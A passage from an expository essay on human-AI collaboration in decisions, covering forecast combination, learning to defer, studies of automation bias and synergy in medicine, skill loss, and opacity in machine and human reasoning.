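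Under the same assumption, synergy always leaves some group no better off than with the doctor alone. In the large-contrast example, the error for type 2 patients rises from 0.35 to 0.46. If the team improved on the doctor for every type, the algorithm would have to be better than the doctor for every type, and then the team couldn't beat the algorithm. A hospital could therefore report higher average accuracy while some patients, older women for example, got worse diagnoses than before it bought the software, and it would find out only if it checked each group separately.

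### Why stated confidence is not enough

Often nobody knows which party is better at which kind of case. The person making the decision may have only two probabilities, such as the radiologist's 30% and the classifier's 60%. Averaging them or following the more confident party seems natural, particularly if both are calibrated.

Peng and colleagues studied every fixed rule of this kind, meaning any rule that turns the two probabilities into a yes or a no without using anything else. They called a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the *worse* of the two parties, whatever the cases, as long as both parties are calibrated. This is a low standard, since a reliable rule doesn't have to improve on anyone. Even so, they proved that every reliable rule follows the same party every time, unless the other party is completely certain. (If the favoured party gives exactly 50%, the rule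 can answer either yes or no, but it must always give the same answer.)

A set of 24 scans built by the method in their proof shows what goes wrong:

| Radiologist | Classifier | Scans | Truth | Answer of the more confident party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 3 | All cancer | No cancer |
| 60% | 0% | 2 | No cancer | No cancer |
| 0% | 30% | 7 | No cancer | No cancer |
| 30% | 60% | 3 | All cancer | No cancer |
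| 0% | 60% | 2 | No cancer | No cancer |
| 30% | 0% | 7 | No cancer | No cancer |

Both the radiologist and the classifier are calibrated. The radiologist gives 60% to five scans, three of which show cancer, 30% to ten, three of which show cancer, and 0% to nine, none of which do. The classifier's counts are the same. If each answers "cancer" whenever its probability is above 50%, each gets 19 of the 24 scans right. Following the more confident of the two gets only 18 right, because 30% is further from 50% than 60% is, so the rule misses all six cancers. Averaging the two probabilities also gets 18 right.

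Someone who knew the joint pattern would get all 24 right by answering "cancer" whenever neither party gives 0%. The two probabilities contain all the information needed, but knowing that each is calibrated isn't enough to know how to interpret them together. The radiologist's 30% is correct for her ten scans as a group, but wrong for each scan once the classifier's figure is known, since the chance of cancer is 100% where the classifier gives 60% and 0% where it gives 0%.

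The first three rows show how the proof works. On those 12 scans, the rule gets nine right, the same as the classifier and one fewer than the radiologist. The last three rows swap the roles of the classifier and the radiologist, so there the rule gets fewer right than the classifier. Over all six rows, the rule is less accurate than either of them. Peng and colleagues show how to build such a set of cases for any rule that sometimes disagrees with the classifier and sometimes with the radiologist.

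The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't imply that averaging usually fails. It also applies only when accuracy is measured by counting right and wrong answers. If the hospital scores the probabilities by squared error instead, the average is always at least as accurate as the less accurate party. On these 24 scans, averaging cuts the total squared error from 3.3 to about 2.5, even though it gives one fewer right answer. A hospital that reports probabilities to patients might therefore want to use the average, but one that has to decide whom to call back can't assume that averaging is safe.

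### Ways round the theorem

The exception for certainty is one way to avoid the theorem's limit. If the hospital follows the radiologist except when the classifier gives 0%, it gets 21 of the 24 scans right. In practice, few people or programs are reliable enough to justify that certainty.

Independence can also help. If three people each have a 70% chance of being right and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority vote is right 78% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet proved the general result in 1785. But a radiologist and a classifier look at the same scan, so their mistakes may be related. Steyvers and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.4.

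A more practical approach is to learn how the two parties behave together from past cases where both answers and the outcome were recorded. Steyvers and colleagues' model did this. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) calls the goal cross-calibration, meaning that a forecast stays correct after accounting for the other party's forecast. It shows that a program can learn to correct forecasts in this way. In one test, language models saw different parts of a maze and had to agree on a move. Exchanging stated probabilities was often no better than exchanging suggested moves until the researchers applied the correction. No people took part, and people's forecasts may be harder to correct because they make fewer of them and their habits change.

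The person and the AI can also produce a set of possible answers together instead of a single answer. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) presents a method for doing this and defines complementarity for such sets in a way that the method can guarantee. This may help a doctor narrow down a diagnosis, but if the set contains both "cancer" and "harmless", someone still has to choose between them.

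Learning to defer avoids combining the answers at all. A program learns from past cases which ones to decide itself and which to pass to a person. David Madras and others introduced the approach in 2018, building on work from 1957 about classifiers that may decline to answer. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, give the best possible rule, which is to pass a case to the person if

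probability that the person is right ≥ probability that the program's best answer is right

The program has to estimate both probabilities from the case itself. If its best answer on a blurred scan has a 70% chance of being right, and the radiologist is right on 80% of similar scans, it should pass the scan to her.

Because only one party decides each case, the two can't pool what they know about it. The program also needs past cases that include both the expert's answer and the correct one. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) notes that its analysis doesn't cover missing records or experts whose behaviour changes, and lists unclear accountability among the risks of sharing decisions this way.

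Experts' accuracy can change, even within a day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. A program that had learned only their average accuracy would pass them too many scans late in the morning. Mou and colleagues therefore built a version that also uses the expert's recent record of right and wrong answers. In tests with simulated experts whose accuracy drifted, it consistently did better than the standard method. A breast-screening service would struggle to use this version to detect a tired radiologist, because the service finds out too late, if at all, whether she was right.

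## What happens when people are given machine advice

In experiments, people given machine advice usually do better than people without it, but worse than the better of the person and the machine working alone.

### The average result

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Some scored accuracy and others scored errors or quality, so the researchers converted the results to a common scale called Hedges' *g*:

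*g* = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation

The differences here are given in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores are spread, with a small correction for small samples. Across 370 effects, people with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But the combination scored 0.23 lower than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.39.

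The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both, with a *g* of 0.46. Where the AI was more accurate, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One group of researchers ran the same design with the same kind of participants on different tasks, and found both patterns:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
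| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues reanalysed follow a similar pattern, though much of it could come from doctors keeping their own answers. That can't explain the result on the bird task, because people who ignored the AI would have stayed at 81% accuracy. Participants must have changed some answers and usually been right to do so.

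The result also depended on the type of task. For decisions, where people choose from a fixed set of options, the combination did worse than the better party by 0.27. For creating content, it did better by 0.19, but this estimate rests on only 34 effects, and the true figure could be zero. One possible reason for the difference is that writing a document involves different kinds of work, so a person can supply the idea while the AI fills in the routine parts. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, but this could also be chance.

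Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall effect in either direction, so it was reasonable to hope that better AI was solving the problem. The same researchers have since tested this in Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, which covers only generative AI and has almost no studies in common with the earlier review:

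| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Effects compared with people alone | 370 | 1,955 |
| Average gain over people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Effects compared with the better party | 370 | 171 |
| Average result against the better party | −0.23 | −0.35 |

An unusual caveat to the newer figures is that AI agents found the papers, decided which to include and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check. Results also vary greatly between experiments, so a particular hospital can't use either average to predict its own.

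Less than a tenth of the effects in the 2026 review came from experiments that tested the AI alone. The other experiments can't show whether the AI would have done better by itself. Experiments in which people and AI handled different parts of the task had better results on both measures. This supports dividing the work, but those experiments may have differed in other ways.

### Where people improved on the machine

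Some recent experiments have found synergy. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) had 69 people play a game managing a shop's stock. In each period, players decided how much of a product to order before knowing how much customers would want. They earned money on each sale and paid to store unsold stock. Some shipments arrived late and others never came.

A standard optimisation formula recommended an order from past demand. A language model could take that recommendation and adjust it, using the date and a description of the product. Each participant played three products, one under each of three arrangements, and the researchers also ran the formula and the model without people. The scores are profits on a common scale:

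| Who placed the orders | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Language model with the formula's advice | 0.482 |
| Person with the formula's advice | 0.466 |
| Person with the language model's advice | 0.534 |
| Language model with occasional guidance from a person | 0.464 |

People advised by the language model earned about 10% more than the model alone or people without the model, whichever earned more. The people without the model still had the formula. But human involvement didn't help when the model placed the orders and people could only give it general guidance every four periods.

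People did well partly because they noticed missing shipments. The formula kept counting a lost order as stock on its way, and the language model sometimes used this count and ordered too little. In summer, participants selling a blazer also ordered less than the model recommended, and they ordered more than it recommended as autumn approached. The model could recognise lost orders and fashion seasons too, though unreliably, so these weren't broken-leg cases. A better model might therefore remove much of the human advantage.

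A higher average doesn't prove that anyone did better than both the machine and their own unaided score. Suppose half of a group score 40 alone, the other half score 60, and the machine scores 50. If the weaker half copy the machine and the stronger half ignore it, the group's average rises from 50 to 55. That is also higher than the machine's score, but the weaker half have only matched the machine and the stronger half have scored the same as they did alone.

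Baek and colleagues couldn't observe how the same person did on the same product both with and without the model, so they compared groups. For each person who worked without the model, they used the higher of her own score and the model's. If, for example, 70% of these adjusted scores were at or below a certain level, but only 30% of the scores of people working with the model were, then at least 40% of people must do better working with the model than the higher of the two separate scores. For the three products, the lower limits on the share of people who gained in this way were about 60%, 30% and 36%. These estimates are rough, with about 23 people in each arrangement for each product, and the average gain per person was clearly above zero for only one product.

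### Conversations with a model

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) found larger gains when people could talk to the AI. It analysed answers from 667 people to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People working alone were right 55.5% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o alone was right 71% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, was right 39% of the time. Talking to GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, and people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. Talking to Llama raised people's accuracy by an estimated 16 points, even though Llama was less accurate than the average person.

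People also improved on questions that the model couldn't answer correctly by itself, so they weren't just copying its answers. A wrong answer might still contain a useful formula, or a person might see her own mistake while explaining the problem. Everyone had worked alone first, but data from people who worked alone a second time suggested that practice didn't cause the improvement.

Riedl and Weidmann then applied their method to a 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and others, in which 1,621 people saw fixed advice from an AI and couldn't reply. As Bansal's team had reported, people with advice did better on average than people or the AI alone. But on every question the AI got wrong, people with advice did worse than people without it. All the gains came from questions the AI got right, so a less accurate AI would have made the partnership look much worse. The two experiments used different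 questions and different kinds of AI, so conversation may not be the only reason for the contrast.

Working well with AI seems to be a partly separate skill from solving problems alone. The people who did best alone tended to do well with a model, but the correlation between the two abilities was at most 0.64. People whose messages showed more awareness of what information the model had or needed did better with it, although they were no better at solving problems alone.

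Medical trials haven't found such clear synergy. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76% for their reasoning and those with only the usual references scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians with the usual references, so access to it hadn't given the other physicians much of its accuracy.

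*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) used the same cases and scoring with 70 physicians, but changed how the physicians worked with the model. The physician and a customised GPT-4 each analysed the case. The model then listed where they agreed and disagreed, criticised each diagnosis and invited discussion. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average. Those who gave their own analysis first scored 75% before they saw the AI's and 82% afterwards. The AI alone scored 87%.

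The redesigned conversation improved the physicians' performance, which the earlier trial's setup had not done. GPT-4 alone scored about the same in both trials, so a better model doesn't explain the difference. Even with its help, the physicians didn't outperform GPT-4 alone. Seeing the AI's analysis improved their final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12. The cases were written summaries, so the trial didn't test how well the arrangement would work with a patient in the room.

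### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice while disregarding information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, and it is one cause of over-reliance. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment by Dratsch and others that closely resembles the radiologist's situation. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

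| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions didn't come from a real AI, and a product that made this many mistakes might quickly lose its users' trust, so these figures aren't estimates of what will happen in practice.

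Language models can also give reasons for a wrong answer. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested their effect in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its answers. They worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six suggestions.

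*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one case in which physicians received a planted, flawed suggestion. A 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that got worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. The planted suggestion was ALS, which is usually fatal, and it cited an electrical test of her muscles that the physicians had never been given. On average, physicians with flawed suggestions scored 73.3% for their reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those with accurate suggestions.

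Zwaan and colleagues objected that this result shows the effect of misinformation, not automation bias. A doctor who believes that a muscle test took place may reason well from a false fact, as she would if a colleague had misread the patient's file. If so, she needs a way to check the facts, and a warning about trusting machines won't be enough. To show automation bias, the researchers would need to compare the effects of the same false statement from a person and from a machine. In the ALS case, though, the physicians had the evidence against the suggestion in front of them, and could also have noticed that the file contained no muscle test.

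The 11.6-point gap is also hard to interpret because every physician had access to AI. Some of the gap may come from wrong suggestions misleading the first group, and some from correct suggestions helping the second. A third group without AI would have separated the two effects.

### When the machine gets worse

A human in the loop is supposed to notice if a machine stops working properly. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They describe their 48 participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI that had supposedly been 96% accurate in earlier tests. The advice was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten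 and none of the last ten.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They did worse than the AI at the start but better from the second block onwards, so they were rejecting some of its mistakes. In those blocks, though, they did worse than people judging the same sounds without advice. After the experiment, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

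There were only two possible answers, and the AI was always wrong in the last block, so anyone who realised this could have scored 100% by choosing the opposite of its answer each time. The researchers had also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, which gave participants an extra clue.

Half of the participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. Their unaided accuracy stayed about the same throughout, but their confidence in their own answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that people who had been told the AI was 96% accurate began to doubt themselves when it disagreed with them. An AI's accuracy is unlikely to fall suddenly to 0% in a hospital, but a slower or patchier decline might be even harder to notice, especially for a doctor who sees only a few of the cases. Schlicker and colleagues therefore want hospitals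 and developers to monitor the AI's results over many patients rather than leave this to individual users.

### Rejecting right advice

People also under-rely on machines. One cause is algorithm aversion, which Dietvorst and colleagues named in 2015 after finding that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a person's forecast, even if they had seen the algorithm do better. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors frequently dismiss accurate suggestions in favour of their first impressions, while accepting wrong ones that fit what they already believe. The radiologists in the knee study also dismissed accurate suggestions, keeping most of their wrong answers when the machine was right.

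These studies can't easily separate people's attitude to machines from the quality of the advice. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) held the advice constant and changed only its label. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work marked 5 out of 10 and attributed the mark to either a colleague or an AI system. The teachers could also see which of the five answers were correct. In some versions four were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. In others only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The teachers then gave their own mark.

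When the mark of 5 was too lenient, labelling it as a colleague's or an AI's made no significant difference to how far teachers' marks were from the fair mark. When it was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague were off by 1.39 points on average, and those who thought it came from an AI were off by 1.59. The researchers' regression estimate of the difference was somewhat larger, at 0.30 points, or 22%. Teachers were therefore less willing to raise a student's mark if they believed a machine had set it.

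Neither automation bias nor algorithm aversion predicts this pattern by itself. On average, the teachers rated the AI as less able and less fair than a human colleague, but they let its harsh marks stand more often. Perhaps they saw a program as strict but consistent, so a low mark from it seemed more believable than a generous one. Teachers who rated its ability more highly tended to leave the harsh mark closer to 5, but the researchers didn't vary that belief, so it may not be the cause. A school that looked only at the average effect on marks could miss the students who lose from this.

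### Whether explanations help

Early evidence on whether explanations help people notice a machine's errors was disappointing. A good explanation might let a radiologist see that a classifier has labelled a fold of skin as a lump, but Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. In a 2023 study led by Sarah Jabbour, which Bihorac describes, 457 American clinicians judged cases of sudden breathing failure. Systematically biased AI predictions reduced their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and showing them which parts of the X-ray the AI had used did little to recover the loss.

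Highlighting part of an image shows a doctor which area the program used, but not why it reached its conclusion. A language model can describe its reasoning in words, which a doctor might find easier to check. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 difficult cases. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's output as either a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short reasons, or step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis.

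| Output shown to the radiologist | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over having no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points |
| Ranked list of five | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. But GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, so the radiologists may have benefited from better answers as well as better explanations. Spitzer and colleagues separately analyzed the cases where all three kinds of output were right or all three were wrong. In those cases, the radiologists were right 90% of the time with a single diagnosis, 96% with a list and 94% with step-by-step reasoning, which no longer had a significant advantage. This comparison excludes the cases where only some of the formats gave a right answer, and it doesn't rule out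 a benefit from the explanation.

The most surprising result came from the list of five diagnoses. Doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too soon. But when GPT-4's first choice and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists given the list followed the wrong advice 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the other two formats. This comparison rests on few cases, and GPT-4's mistakes weren't on the same cases in each format. Still, a hospital shouldn't assume that showing doctors more possibilities will make them more critical.

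The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations had no significant effect, while their 2026 review associated them with larger gains over people alone. One possible reason is that language models give more useful explanations than earlier programs did. Another is that explanations make people accept an AI's answers more often. If the AI is more accurate than the people it advises, this would raise their average score even if they were no better at noticing its mistakes. To show that explanations improve judgement, an experiment has to report how often people reject wrong advice as well as how often they accept right advice.

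### Judging before seeing the advice

Another common proposal is for people to write down their own answer before they see the machine's. This is meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency to shift one's own answer towards the first one seen. Researchers quoted in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* found that both laypeople and physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation first. The effect was particularly strong for physicians when the recommendation came with an explanation.

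The trials that measured accuracy are less favourable to judging before seeing the advice. In the heart-sound trial, people who judged first did no better overall. In the last block, where every piece of advice was wrong, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who judged first scored 82%, three points lower than those who saw the AI's advice first, though this difference could be due to chance. They also scored about nine points lower on the final diagnosis and the next steps.

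Judging a case before seeing the AI's advice can make people less deferential without making them more accurate, because a physician who scores 75% alone is often right to defer to an AI that scores 87%. In the heart-sound trial deferring was a bad choice, but many participants still gave up opinions they had already formed.

The order also affects the machine's analysis. Everett and colleagues examined 58 of the exchanges and found that when the physician had gone first and the AI had read her analysis, its list included all three of her diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. A physician might take such agreement as independent support for her view, even though the model has partly repeated it. Amin and colleagues warn about this double counting. Software can easily prevent it by having the model record its own analysis before reading the physician's. Bihorac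 suggests that hospitals choosing a diagnostic tool should ask for a demonstration in which the physician and the model each record an analysis before seeing the other's, and then see what happens when they disagree.

### Warnings and training

A warning can be useful if it appears only when the advice is doubtful. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested this with 72 physicians trained in AI in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). As in the earlier trial, each physician saw six cases and could consult a model, this time ChatGPT-5.1, whose suggestions contained three planted errors. Half the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test. For each case, they saw a rating of the suggestion's accuracy and a green, amber or red light, based on the average assessment of three other language models. These physicians scored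 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The researchers call this a nudge, a small change in how a choice appears that steers people without restricting them. But the lights also gave the physicians new information, since a red light meant that other models' outputs cast doubt on the suggestion. The trial didn't test the accuracy figure and the lights separately, so it can't show whether the physicians were thinking harder or just following the lights.

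The lights may also work less well on real mistakes. The researchers had inserted the errors into one model's suggestions, so there was no reason to expect other models to make the same ones. When mistakes are real, different models may well make the same one, as the image classifiers that Steyvers and colleagues tested often did. If all three checking models made the same mistake as the first model, the physician would see a green light next to the wrong answer.

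Training is the easiest remedy for organisations to adopt, but there is little evidence on what it achieves. The physicians in the planted-error trial had 20 hours of AI training, and flawed suggestions still affected their scores, though they might have done even worse without the course. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* also recruited only physicians with AI training, 60 of them, so it can't isolate the effect of training either. A better test would randomly assign some doctors to the course and give everyone the same mixture of right and wrong advice. Courses usually explain that models make mistakes, but doctors also need to recognise which answers are wrong. For that, they may need practice on cases where they soon learn the correct answer.

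### Losing skill

All of these remedies rely on a person who could do the task without the machine. She may gradually lose that ability if she seldom uses it, as people feared pilots would when autopilots took over much of the flying. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported evidence of this in Polish clinics that had begun using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28% of patients before the clinics introduced AI and in 22% afterwards.

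That is a large fall over a few months, and a missed adenoma can do serious harm. But the study didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed over the same period, so it can't establish that AI caused the fall.

Students risk never acquiring the skill. Bihorac describes a 2026 trial by Fan and colleagues with fourth-year medical students in China. One group could ask an AI for answers, another used an AI that only asked them to explain their reasoning, and a third had no AI. A week after the researchers withdrew the tools, every student tried one difficult case alone. Among those who had started with the questioning AI, 24.6% made the right diagnosis, compared with 14.4% of those who could ask for answers from the start and 9% of those who had worked without AI.

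These results suggest that the kind of help matters, and that a tool can build skill if it leaves the reasoning to the student. They don't support a simple ban on AI in teaching, because the students without it did worst. However, the test was a single case, and the analysis left out 107 of the 496 students who entered the trial. The trial also provides little evidence about how ten years of daily AI use would affect a doctor. Vaccaro and colleagues note that the experiments in their 2026 review don't establish how working with AI affects people's skills in the long run.

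Skill loss could also distort the measurement of augmentation. On the 100 difficult scans, the classifier raised the radiologist's score from 80 to 86, a gain of 6. Suppose that after several years she scores only 74 without the classifier and still 86 with it. Augmentation has doubled to 12, although her diagnoses are no more accurate than before with the classifier and are less accurate when the software is down.

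## Opacity in machines and in people

If a patient asks why the hospital called her back, the hospital can get only the 70% figure from the classifier. The radiologist can give reasons, but they may not be the ones that led to the decision.

### What opacity is

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) gives the most influential definition of opacity. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if she doesn't know all of its relevant steps at that time, and *essentially* opaque to her if, given her nature, she can't know them all.

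On this definition, opacity is relative to a person. Northpointe's engineers know how COMPAS produces a defendant's score, but the defendant doesn't. Opacity can also change with time. The AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture became slightly less opaque to Dana Moshkovitz after another AI explained what one component was for.

Whether a process is opaque depends largely on which steps count as relevant. The radiologist doesn't need to know the voltage in every transistor, but she would want to know if the classifier was responding to a label at the edge of the scan rather than to the specks. Humphreys gives the example of a step in a proof that one mathematician considers essential and another finds too trivial to mention.

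Suppose the classifier does ten billion multiplications for each scan. Checking one every second, without sleeping, would take a person more than 300 years. If all those steps are relevant, the process is essentially opaque to any human. Even a complete record might not help much. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce a mountain of tape, and nobody would know how to find the water's temperature or turbulence in it.

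Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, separates three sources of opacity. They call for different remedies:

| Source | Example | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | A company won't reveal how it calculates a risk score | Publishing the method or showing it to an auditor |
| Lack of technical skill | A defendant's lawyer obtains the code but can't read it | Hiring someone who can |
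| The scale and workings of machine learning | The expert can read the code but can't follow how millions of learned numbers produced the score | A simpler model, or better tools for studying this one |

Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects that accounts like these put too much weight on people's limitations, because some opacity in simulations and machine learning has other causes. He may be right about the causes, but opacity would still matter only when someone wants to know the steps and doesn't know them.

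Opaque systems are often complex, unpredictable and unreliable, but each of these properties can occur without the others. A card trick is opaque to the audience even if the method is simple and the magician finds the right card every time, as everyone expects. A large company's payroll is complex, but its accountant can follow every line, predict the total and get it right. A name drawn from a hat is unpredictable, though the method is simple, fair and open to view. A stopped clock is unreliable because it is nearly always wrong, but anyone can predict what it will show tomorrow and explain why.

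A hospital that confuses these properties may choose the wrong remedy. Explaining the classifier wouldn't make it more accurate, and the classifier could have a good record on past scans while still relying on the label.

### How well people know their own reasons

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When asked directly, nearly everyone denied that position had mattered.

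They also drew on an older experiment by Norman Maier, who asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. When someone got stuck, Maier walked past and casually set one cord swinging. The person typically tied a weight to a cord and made a pendulum within 45 seconds. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned the hint. Maier also showed some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, before the real one. All of them said that the useless hint had helped and that the real one hadn't.

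Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain a decision may be picking a plausible cause rather than remembering how they made the decision, and that they are right when that cause happens to be the real one. In an experiment that supports this well, students read a harrowing scene from a John Updike novel, with or without a passage about a baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of the students who read it said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read the passage predicted almost the same effect, so reading it gave the others no visible advantage in explaining their own reactions.

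Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, asked people to explain choices they hadn't made. Participants picked the more attractive of two faces in photographs. On some trials, the researcher secretly swapped the photographs and asked participants why they had chosen the one they were now shown. They often didn't notice the swap, and gave reasons for preferring the face they had just rejected. According to the British Psychological Society, these reasons were about as detailed, emotional and confident as the reasons for real choices. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

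Some people do notice the swaps. In a later experiment, reported in *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, people detected 34% of swaps when the faces were neutral and 18% when they were sad. Detection rates also depend on when people are asked. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that only about 10% of adolescents pointed out a swap when it happened, but more than half said afterwards that they had noticed. Some may have been too polite to speak up, and others may have realised only when the question revealed the trick. Johansson said that interviews after the 2005 experiment had ruled out embarrassment as the explanation for its results.

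People may also forget why they chose one stranger's face over another because the choice matters too little to them. But when researchers swapped jams, people noticed no more than half of the swaps, even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

Critics have questioned how much the stocking experiment proves. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that it tested whether shoppers knew the causes of their decision, whereas introspection is supposed to reveal the deciding itself. A shopper might correctly report that she compared the weave of each pair without knowing that position had influenced the comparison. That is a fair defence of introspection, but it won't reassure someone who suspects that a judge's decisions depend on race, because he wants to know about the hidden cause. Nisbett and Wilson also admitted that they had looked for situations in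 which people would be wrong about themselves, though they added that their own guesses about what would influence people were no better.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent, each described by nine features such as its size and the traffic nearby, and then said how much each feature had counted. The researchers calculated the real weights from the choices. The average correlation between a person's stated and calculated weights was 0.80 in one version, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 in a version with films. Many people had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but excluding these people lowered the correlations only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

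Participants might have inferred their weights from their own choices, as an outsider could. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each participant's choices to an observer, who was paid for accuracy. The participants still described their own weights better than the observers did, so they seem to have had some inside knowledge. They were less accurate in reporting which mental shortcuts they had used to combine the features.

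People can therefore sometimes explain themselves well, at least when the facts come as a short list of named items. Reading a scan is much less like working from such a list. Morris and colleagues themselves give the brain's early visual processing as an example of something nobody can observe from the inside.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell", and called this tacit knowledge. People can recognise a face among thousands without being able to say how. In an earlier book, he described a medical student listening to a specialist discuss chest X-rays. At first the student sees only the heart, the ribs and some blotches. After a few weeks he begins to see the lungs, although nobody has given him a rule for doing it.

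Polanyi's specialist makes correct judgements but can't explain them, whereas the stocking shoppers gave wrong explanations for their choices. A radiologist could do both by correctly calling a patient back and then giving a reason that played no part in the decision. Tacit knowledge can sometimes be put into words, though. Careful interviews brought out much of what Gary Klein's nurses knew.

### The double-standard argument

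If people are this opaque, it may seem unfair to demand that machines explain themselves. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, make this case. They accept that transparency is valuable, but suspect that critics of algorithms overestimate how much of it people provide. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their reasoning in three steps, which in paraphrase are:

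1. The AI systems that people call opaque are no less transparent than human decision-makers.
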